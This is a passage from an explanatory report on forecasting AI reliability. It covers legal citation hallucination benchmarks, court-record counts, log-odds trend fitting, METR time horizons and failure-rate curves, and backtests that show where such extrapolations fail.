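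Length is another obstacle. The excerpts had a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on almost 30% of the excerpts. Running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues examined in detail. GPT-5 also wasted steps by repeating searches, so a larger limit would help only partly. Checking a full brief would take either hundreds of steps or a separate run for each passage.

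### Does the case support the claim?

After finding the right decision, a checker still has to judge whether it supports the point it is cited for. Demir and Canbaz's *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested this step separately by giving models the full text. The benchmark has 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

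A quarter of the claims are true, and half contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing a dissenting judge's view to the majority. The decision neither supports nor contradicts the remaining quarter. Seven models sorted the claims into these groups with 81% to 97% accuracy.

The models spotted contradictions more easily than missing support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address. The hardest claims to classify were that the court had relied on another relevant case, when the decision never mentioned that case. The models classified only 72% of these correctly. This is a serious weakness in a citation checker, because a model that invents legal support often adds something plausible to a real decision.

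The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, accepted only 3.5% of the false or unsupported claims. Demir and Canbaz had used that model to collect example claims, and apparently to write the test claims, which may have given it an advantage. Some of the recorded errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identified that offense only by its section number in the traffic law, so the benchmark treats the claim as unsupported, although a lawyer would probably accept it.

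Only eight claims misled all seven models, and Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models to reduce errors. A simple majority vote wouldn't necessarily help, because four or more models were wrong on 4.7% of the claims, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%. A second model would be more useful for flagging disagreements for a person to resolve.

These accuracy figures are higher than those in LePhantomCite mainly because the task is easier. The model doesn't have to extract the claim from a brief, find the decision or decide when to stop searching. Recognizing a misrepresented case with the right text in hand now looks easier than getting that text.

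### The growing list of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. News reports often cite its total as a sign that the problem is getting worse. The totals below come from Willison (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill (2026), a company that writes about the risks to law firms.

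| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

A running total can only go up, so the last column is more informative. The pace of additions roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, then leveled off. That might mean models have become more accurate or lawyers more careful, but it could also reflect a summer lull in the courts or a limit on how fast Charlotin can add decisions. Some additions are older decisions that he found late.

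Britain shows no such leveling off. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) put the total at 76 on September 3, 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) put it at 100 on October 28. These numbers are small, and because the list includes suspected cases, the total depends partly on how closely people are looking.

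Charlotin lists court decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and occasionally ones that discuss an unconfirmed allegation. Because each entry is a decision rather than a false citation, a brief with ten invented cases may add only one entry. An invented case that nobody noticed adds none. In one Kansas case, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's checking program, which he sells, found at least two.

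The 50 most recent entries in an early 2026 version of the database are dated between January 13 and 26. Of these, 30 concern people without a lawyer, 18 concern lawyers, and the other two involve a prosecutor in California and a judge in India. Fabricated material appears in 47 of the entries and misrepresented material in 16. An invented case is much easier to detect, so this doesn't show that misrepresentation is rarer.

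Only two of the 50 entries name the AI tool, ChatGPT in both cases, so the database can't show whether newer models cause fewer problems than older ones. People caught with hallucinated citations have most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). That makes the free ChatGPT models in the Princeton experiment more relevant to these records than the expensive research systems at the top of Vals AI's ranking.

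Riana Pfefferkorn studied who files such documents, using American cases from Charlotin's database. Her article, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, leaves out people who represent themselves, so its results describe only lawyers who were caught. She also left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned in court about hallucinations in his brief, because they hadn't yet issued a written opinion. A case may therefore be missing from the records for months after a court notices the problem.

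### How the count can rise while models improve

The number of false citations on record is the product of six factors:

recorded false citations = *F* × *A* × *N* × *E* × *M* × *D*

*F* is the number of filings, *A* is the share written with AI, and *N* is the number of citations in each AI-assisted filing. *E* is the share of those citations the AI gets wrong, and it is the only variable that measures the model's error rate. *M* is the share of wrong citations that nobody removes before filing, and *D* is the share of those that a court finds and writes about.

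In an invented example, the model makes a third as many errors per citation in the second year, but more people use it, it cites more cases, and judges have learned what to look for.

| Factor | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings (*F*) | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Written with AI (*A*) | 5% | 20% |
| Citations in each (*N*) | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong citations (*E*) | 6% | 2% |
| Not removed before filing (*M*) | 20% | 20% |
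| Found and written about (*D*) | 5% | 10% |
| False citations on record | 300 | 1,320 |

The count more than quadruples. Counting filings with at least one false citation, which is closer to Charlotin's method, gives almost the same result, an increase from about 280 to about 1,280. The count could also fall even if models were getting worse, if judges became so used to fabricated cases that they stopped writing about them.

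In the Princeton experiment, *N* rose from one model to the next. Liu and colleagues also expect *F* to grow, because cheaper drafting encourages people to file more. As for *M*, lawyers who have had to explain themselves to judges often cite a lack of time, and many people without a lawyer don't know that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues find that people without a lawyer account for a growing share of the hallucinations each year, which would tend to raise *M* because they have fewer ways to check.

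*D* is the hardest factor to estimate, and it could be very small. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing about 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025. If one in 100 contained a fabricated citation, more than 6,000 cases would be affected. Charlotin's database had 1,492 American decisions in October 2026, including decisions from state courts and other years. The real number of affected cases could be several times the recorded number without anyone noticing.

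The court count is a reasonable measure of how much trouble hallucinations cause judges, but forecasting model accuracy requires a measure of *E*. Researchers could get one by repeating the Princeton experiment with current models, with and without search. To estimate how many false citations reach the courts, they could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year, including citations no judge had questioned. If 1% of citations were false, 100 filings with 20 citations each would contain about 20 false ones. That would be enough to detect a large change between years, but not a small one.

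## How can a benchmark trend be turned into a forecast for one task?

If researchers repeated the Princeton citation experiment with every new generation of models, they would have a series of dated error rates. A forecaster could extend that series to estimate when a model will probably get fewer than, say, one citation in 3,000 wrong. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Define the task and the reliability it needs. Nobody can check a forecast that AI will be "good at posters", but anyone can check whether 99% of 20-word English posters have every requested word right on the first attempt. The written rules that decide whether a forecast came true are called its resolution criteria.
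2. Choose the benchmark closest to the task. For false citations, a direct count is better than a score for whole legal answers.
3. Collect dated scores under one test setup, with the same questions, tools, number of attempts and scoring program throughout.
4. Transform the scores so that progress near 100% stays visible.
5. Fit a line to the transformed scores.
6. Extend the line to the required level and put an interval around the date.
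7. Convert the benchmark's unit into the user's, for example from words to posters.
8. Allow for the time before users can get the new model and start relying on it.

The fitted line depends on which models go into it. A forecast for the best available system should use only models that set a record when they came out. A forecast for people with free accounts should use the free default models, as Liu and colleagues did. Mixing the two would make the release of a cheap model look like a setback.

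### Why a straight line fails near 100%

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 90% in a year. A straight line through these scores rises 2.5 points a month, so it reaches 100% four months later and an impossible 110% four months after that. The line also implies that going from 98% to 99% is no harder than going from 60% to 61%, although it requires removing half of the remaining errors rather than one in 40.

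Log-odds avoid both problems. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the log-odds grow without limit as the score approaches 100%. In the example, they rise by 1.79 in a year, from 0.41 to 2.20. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.60, so the remaining rise of 2.40 would take about 16 months at the same pace. Reaching 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.91, would take about 32 months from the same starting point.

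Going from 99% to 99.9% adds a "nine" to the score and removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. Each further nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so if the log-odds rise in a straight line, each nine takes roughly the same time, here about 15 months. The straight line is an assumption, and two scores aren't enough to test it, because other curves pass through the same two scores and give very different dates. The table counts these dates from the day of the 90% score.

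| Quantity that changes at a steady rate | Score halfway through the year | 99% reached after | 99.9% reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 75% | 3.6 months | 4 months |
| Probit (the score's position on a bell curve) | 78% | 12 months | 21 months |
| Log-odds | 79% | 16 months | 32 months |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 80% | 20 months | 40 months |

Halfway through the year, the last three curves are within about two points of each other. A 200-question test has a standard error of about three points at that level, which is too large to distinguish them. Yet their dates for reaching 99.9% differ by up to 19 months. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size. A forecaster should therefore state which transformation the forecast uses and show how much the date changes under another.

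With a longer series, the forecaster can hide the latest scores, fit each curve to the rest and see which one predicts the hidden scores best. The comparison is most useful when the hidden scores are above 95%, where the curves diverge.

Some benchmark scores also need a correction before the transformation. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options (the floor), and wrong answers in the key limit even a perfect system to a score below 100% (the ceiling). The corrected score is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). If 3% of the answers in the example's key were wrong, the ceiling would be 97%, and the model would reach a true 99% after 12 months instead of 16.

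### How wide to make the interval

The two scores in the example are estimates from a limited number of questions. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of questions and *p* is the score. For 200 questions, it is 0.14 at a score of 60% and 0.24 at 90%. Including both errors in the calculation gives a 95% interval of 10 to 27 months for the 99% date and 22 to 49 months for the 99.9% date.

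Even with perfect measurement, models scatter around a trend because some releases are better than others. The usual interval for a future point on a fitted line extends this far on each side:

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)²)

Here *n* is the number of dated scores, *s* is their typical distance from the line, *x* is the forecast date, *xᵢ* are the dates of the scores, and x̄ is the average of those dates. The last term under the root grows as *x* moves further from x̄. The multiplier *t* is larger for shorter series, which widens the interval. For a 95% interval, it is 12.7 with three scores, 3.2 with five and 2.3 with ten, compared with 1.96 for a very long series.

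Suppose the example had five scores, three months apart and typically 0.2 away from the log-odds line. Sixteen months after the last score, the line reaches 99%, but the interval for that date runs from 95% to 99.8%. The model could be getting anywhere from one answer in 20 to one in 500 wrong.

Selective reporting makes scores too high as well as less certain. A developer might try five test setups and publish the best result. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five is about 2.3 points too high on average. Lowering the 90% score to 87.7% moves the forecast date for reaching 99% from 16 months away to 20. A forecaster can fit the trend twice, with and without developers' own scores, and make the interval cover both results. Using scores from one independent tester who runs every model the same way is better still.

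Release dates add a further delay. If new models come out every four months, the first one above the required level appears up to four months after the trend line crosses it, or two months later on average. If the uncertainties are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. With a standard deviation of five months for the trend date and three months for the time until adoption, the total is √(25 + 9), or 5.8 months. The time until adoption therefore widens the interval only a little, but it can move the whole forecast later.

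### From the benchmark's unit to the user's

If the score in the example counted single words, the 99% reached after 16 months would not be enough for 20-word posters. Those posters need 99.95% per word, which would take about 36 months. A citation error rate of one in 3,000 would take about 39 months. Both conversions assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, the dates would be earlier.

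The user's requests may also be harder than the benchmark's. A small test on a sample of those requests can measure the difference. Suppose the best model gets 90% of the benchmark right but only 75% of the user's requests. Its odds of success are nine to one on the benchmark and three to one on the requests, a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, in log-odds. That is about seven months of progress at the pace in the example. If the gap stays the same, the user should expect 99% on their requests after 23 months instead of 16.

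### Predicting one test from many

A new benchmark often has too few dated scores to fit its own trend line. One solution is to estimate each model's general ability from many benchmarks, extend the trend in ability into the future, and use it to predict scores on the new benchmark.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. They model each score as

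score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all three quantities at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

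The formula doesn't contain dates, but the capability of record-setting models rose in a nearly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because a benchmark's log-odds equal *α* × (*C* − *D*), they should also rise in a straight line. This supports using log-odds, although Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve in advance and had little data to test it above 99%.

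To forecast a benchmark, a forecaster estimates its *α* and *D* from the models already tested on it, then applies the trend in *C*. In the invented example, log-odds rose by 1.79 while capability would have risen by about 0.55, so *α* is about 3.3. Uncertainty in the capability trend alone gives a range of 13 to 20 months for the 99% date.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, using only data from before September 2024 to predict the following year, and the prediction was slightly low. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When they fitted two lines instead of one, they found a rise of 0.35 units per year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. The pace may have changed again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the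 evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress on the benchmark in the example also doubled in speed, its 99% date would come after 8 months instead of 16.

A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models scored higher than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and lower than it predicted on one that requires interpreting images. The index would be a poor guide to false citations if a generally stronger model guessed more often. It would be even less useful for lettering in generated images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes the index as covering coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

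Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use three ability scores instead of one. They took the results of 77 open models on standard benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that vary most from model to model. Three combinations, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation. The predicted success rate on another task is

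success rate ≈ σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *a*)

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are the three ability scores, and the forecaster estimates the other numbers from models already tested on the task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted this equation to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which other researchers had thought unpredictable because success seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The predictions were accurate, even though most of the weaker models did poorly on those tasks. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models. Four months later, they compared these with the results of 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B, and the curves still fitted well. Twelve carefully chosen models gave almost as good a fit as all 47.

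These are the best backtests of any method here, but they don't test the date in a forecast. The equation predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others, so the forecaster still has to predict when a model with those other scores will exist. The tests also measured average squared error in accuracy, which hardly changes if a prediction of 99% should have been 99.9%.

### Predicting from training compute

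Training compute is the number of calculations a developer spends on training a model. It is attractive for forecasting because chips and data centers take time to build, so outsiders can partly foresee it. The usual equation is again a straight line in log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* × ln(compute) + *a*

Ruan and colleagues found that general ability closely followed the logarithm of compute within a single family of models trained in the same way. In most families, compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in ability. Across families, compute predicted much less accurately than the ability scores did, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

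A forecast based on compute alone can miss much of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 capability units. They estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with no increase in compute, which is more than half of the total trend. The share missed would probably be larger for lettering in images, where new methods have mattered more than size.

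Measures of progress that usually move together can diverge. In 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its models predict unseen text, the ability that the first stage of training directly improves. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's possible explanation for why these data break from their earlier trend while the ECI and METR's own index do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A forecaster who relied on text prediction alone would have expected a jump in abilities that the two indexes don't show.

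### Tasks measured in human time

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, which avoids the ceiling of a fixed benchmark for as long as testers can find longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Skilled professionals first do the tasks, which are mostly software work, and METR records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

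success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness. The log-odds of success on a task of fixed length are therefore −*β* × ln(*t*/*h*), and they rise in a straight line if *h* keeps doubling at a steady pace.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), *h* has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If *β* is 1 and the doubling time is 131 days, each additional nine of reliability on a fixed task takes about 14 months.

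The table shows how the horizons have grown. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others are from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model (year) | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
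| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the strongest models fail few of METR's tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a separate estimate, the model solved nearly all of the test problems, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon for answers without written reasoning at 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to no upper limit.

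METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continues for some abilities, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful. It is easy to verify that a citation exists, but deciding whether the case supports an argument can require judgment, so the two abilities may follow different trends.

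The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for people who need reliable work. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the 80% horizon was a fourth to a sixth as long. The two grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach 80% on tasks of a given length 9 to 11 months after models first reached 50%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task lengths from models' results instead of timing people, found a smaller gap, with horizons of about 40 minutes at 80% and two hours at 50%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

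The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress. METR's own revisions also changed individual horizons substantially. Its new set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, and correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

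Extrapolating a steady growth rate can still produce a poor forecast. In January 2026 Cotra used the trend to predict a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half the predicted 24 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast the two kinds of measure. The ECI can combine many benchmarks, but its units have no everyday meaning, while human time is easy to understand. Ho and colleagues found a way to convert between them. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest:

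horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. For GPT-5, which has a capability score of 2.65, the fitted relationship gives a horizon of about three hours. METR's two estimates were 2.3 and 3.6 hours.

Applying the result to real work is much less certain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each, so someone who ignored the gap could expect a system nearly two years too early. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, a fixed correction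 would not be enough.

The human times for separate items shouldn't be added together to get a task's length either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Checking 87 citations at five minutes each takes a person more than seven hours, but a model with a seven-hour horizon may get all of them right less than half the time. The forecaster has to estimate the success rate on a five-minute task and then calculate the chance of 87 successes.

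### A constant rate of failure

Few of METR's data concern success rates as high as 99%, so any estimate at that level depends on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible shape. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute:

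success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as doubling the number of words on a poster does. The horizons for any two success rates *p* and *q* have the ratio ln *p* / ln *q*, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, models would reach 99% on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two more years.

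Ord's constant-rate model fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer number to estimate. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord no longer considered it the best description. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a number *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task (*k* = 1 means a constant rate). Every AI model had a *k* below 1, usually around 0.6, so its estimated failure rate falls as the task goes on. For a given 50% horizon, an AI model with *k* below 1 does better than Ord had assumed on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones.

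The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. The table gives horizons for a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve with *β* = 1 | Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
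| 99.9% | 1 minute | 43 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

If horizons double every 131 days, each additional nine of reliability takes about 14 months under the first two curves but 24 months under the third. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. When fitted to the real data, the two curves gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

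Zhao (2026) showed that the falling failure rate may come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, rather than from a change within each task. If every task has its own constant failure rate, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones, models fail nearly all the hard tasks as length increases, and most of the remaining successes are on easy ones. The average curve then flattens as if the failure rate fell during each task. Zhao proved that Weibull curves with *k* below 1, and METR's curve with *β* of 1 or less, can always arise in this way.

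METR's data strongly suggest such a mixture. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with one recurring task therefore learns more from 20 attempts at that task than from the average curve. Repeated runs also directly measure consistency. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which models succeed four times in a row half the time, which was about 2.3 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant.

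All these curves also assume that the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work done alone. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking each for a series of steps and then for a series twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists in that version's prompts. If the same is true of legal drafting, a citation error rate measured in ten-citation documents would be too low for an 87-citation brief, and the forecaster should measure it in documents as long as the ones the lawyer will file.

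## What makes such extrapolations fail?

The Princeton citation experiment provides a simple test of the log-odds method. A forecaster in August 2024 might have wanted to know how often the free version of ChatGPT would invent citations at the end of 2025. Liu and colleagues list their models under OpenAI's version names, most of which contain a date, so anyone can fit a line to the early error rates and compare its prediction with GPT-5.1's actual error rate.

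| Model | Version date | False citations | Log-odds of a false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first version tested | November 6, 2023 | about 25% | −1.10 |
| GPT-4o, best version | August 6, 2024 | 1.23% | −4.39 |
| GPT-5.1, projected | November 13, 2025 | 0.005% | −9.95 |
| GPT-5.1, observed | November 13, 2025 | 6.57% | −2.65 |

The log-odds of a false citation fell by 3.29 in the 274 days between the first two models. At the same pace, they would have fallen by another 5.57 in the 464 days to GPT-5.1, to about one false citation in 21,000. GPT-5.1 got about one in 15 wrong, nearly 1,400 times the projected rate. Other curves would also have given forecasts that were far too low. A steady fall in the logarithm of the error rate gives 0.0075%, and a straight line through the raw percentages reaches zero two weeks after the August 2024 model.

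The projection depends a good deal on the starting point. Liu and colleagues also tested a GPT-3.5 version from January 25, 2024, and they put the error rate of the GPT-3.5 models at around 25%. A line from that version to the same GPT-4o model gives an error rate of 0.0005% for GPT-5.1, a tenth of the first projection. The new projection is lower only because the line covers the same improvement over six months instead of nine. In effect, the forecaster has observed a single jump between two model families rather than a steady pace of improvement.

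Two points also aren't enough to estimate how wrong the line may be, because a line passes exactly through any two points. If each model wrote about 1,000 citations and errors were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1 based on sampling error alone would be 0.001% to 0.02%. The observed rate is 300 times the upper end. With GPT-5.1 added as a third point, the 95% interval for any later date is too wide to be useful, covering practically every error rate from 0% to 100%.

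The backtest shows that the pace of improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o did not continue, but a single series can't establish that log-odds lines usually fail. A series that had kept improving would also have been less likely to be chosen as an example.

### The system changes

OpenAI chose the models in this series for commercial reasons. It had sold a stronger model, GPT-4, since March 2023, but free users went straight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Part of the fall in false citations therefore came from OpenAI's decision to offer a stronger model for free, and a forecaster who attributed the whole fall to nine months of technical progress would have overestimated the pace. One of the eight models, "chatgpt-4o-latest", has no date in its name, and OpenAI could change the model behind it without notice.

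Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models legal questions that required citations, then two further questions in the same conversation. An automatic judge looked up a sample of up to 1,500 claims per model. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source was wrong or did not support the claim, so the hallucination rates are much higher than rates of false citations.

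| Setting | GPT-5.2 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.4% | not listed |
| Low reasoning effort | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |
| Default effort with web search | 35.6% | 33.0% |

Without a change of model, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to high lowers the log-odds of an error by 0.92, more than half of the rise from the best GPT-4o model to GPT-5.1 in the Princeton series. On these questions, search helped Claude Opus 4.5 considerably but didn't help GPT-5.2, so a forecaster can't allow for search by subtracting a fixed amount from a closed-book error rate.

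The length of the conversation also affects the error rate. Fan and colleagues found that errors became more common in later answers on tasks that required citations, and that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A test of single answers would not detect either effect. Higher reasoning effort also made GPT-5.2 cite more sources (920 different ones at high effort, compared with 647 with none), so errors per document may fall less than the error rate per claim.

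### The measure changes

An error rate can fall even when the model hasn't changed. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and kept the 400 answers. A program extracted every statute article cited in the answers and looked it up in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the article wasn't in the database.

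Ovcharov did this twice with the same answers, using two databases from the same national registry. The first, from May 2026, had about 467,000 records of courts citing statutes. The second, from ten weeks later, had 331 million.

| Model | Apparent error rate, small database | Apparent error rate, large database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
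| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The log-odds of an error fell by about 4.3 on average. This improvement was larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and it came entirely from the database. A forecaster who mistook the two results for successive test scores would have expected legal hallucinations to disappear within months.

The second database also covered more kinds of law, so Ovcharov ran a simulation to isolate the effect of size. If a database keeps a random share *p* of all records, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the size of the small database, an article with 1,000 citations has a better than three in four chance of appearing, while one with 100 citations has about a one in seven chance. The simulation used no information about the models, yet it came within 1.8 percentage points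 of their measured scores on average. The models did not all come within five points of their final scores until the database had about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the small one.

Ovcharov also checked the supposed errors against a separate register of legislation. The small database had flagged 54 different citations by a fifth system, which had its own legal search, and all 54 articles were real. The large database flagged only four citations across all systems. Two were fabrications, one was real, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the last, which may be a repealed article.

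The ranking of the four models also changed, but when Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions, no two models differed reliably at any database size. The differences seen with the small database mostly reflected its gaps, and almost none remained with the large one. More questions might reveal differences between the models.

Case citations are more vulnerable to this problem than statute citations, because there are far more cases and most of them are obscure. Liu and colleagues avoided most of it by checking Westlaw as well as the free database CourtListener. CourtListener alone lacks about a tenth of the citations in real briefs, so a test that relied on it would mark about 10% of a perfect lawyer's citations as wrong. The measured error rate would rise as models cited less famous cases, even if every citation were correct.

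The Princeton team's test of automatic citation checkers shows how much revising a paper can change a model's reported scores. GPT-5 caught 18.2% of the wrong pinpoint pages in the May 2026 version and 52.8% in the current one. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, fell from 60.5% to 55.0%. Because the model is GPT-5 in both versions, neither change is evidence about progress from one model to the next.

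### Wrong answers in the key

About 3% of the items in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, contain errors. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1% on it, according to Fan and colleagues. If a model loses the point on every flawed item, a perfect model would score about 97%, and GPT-5's accuracy on the remaining items is about 98%.

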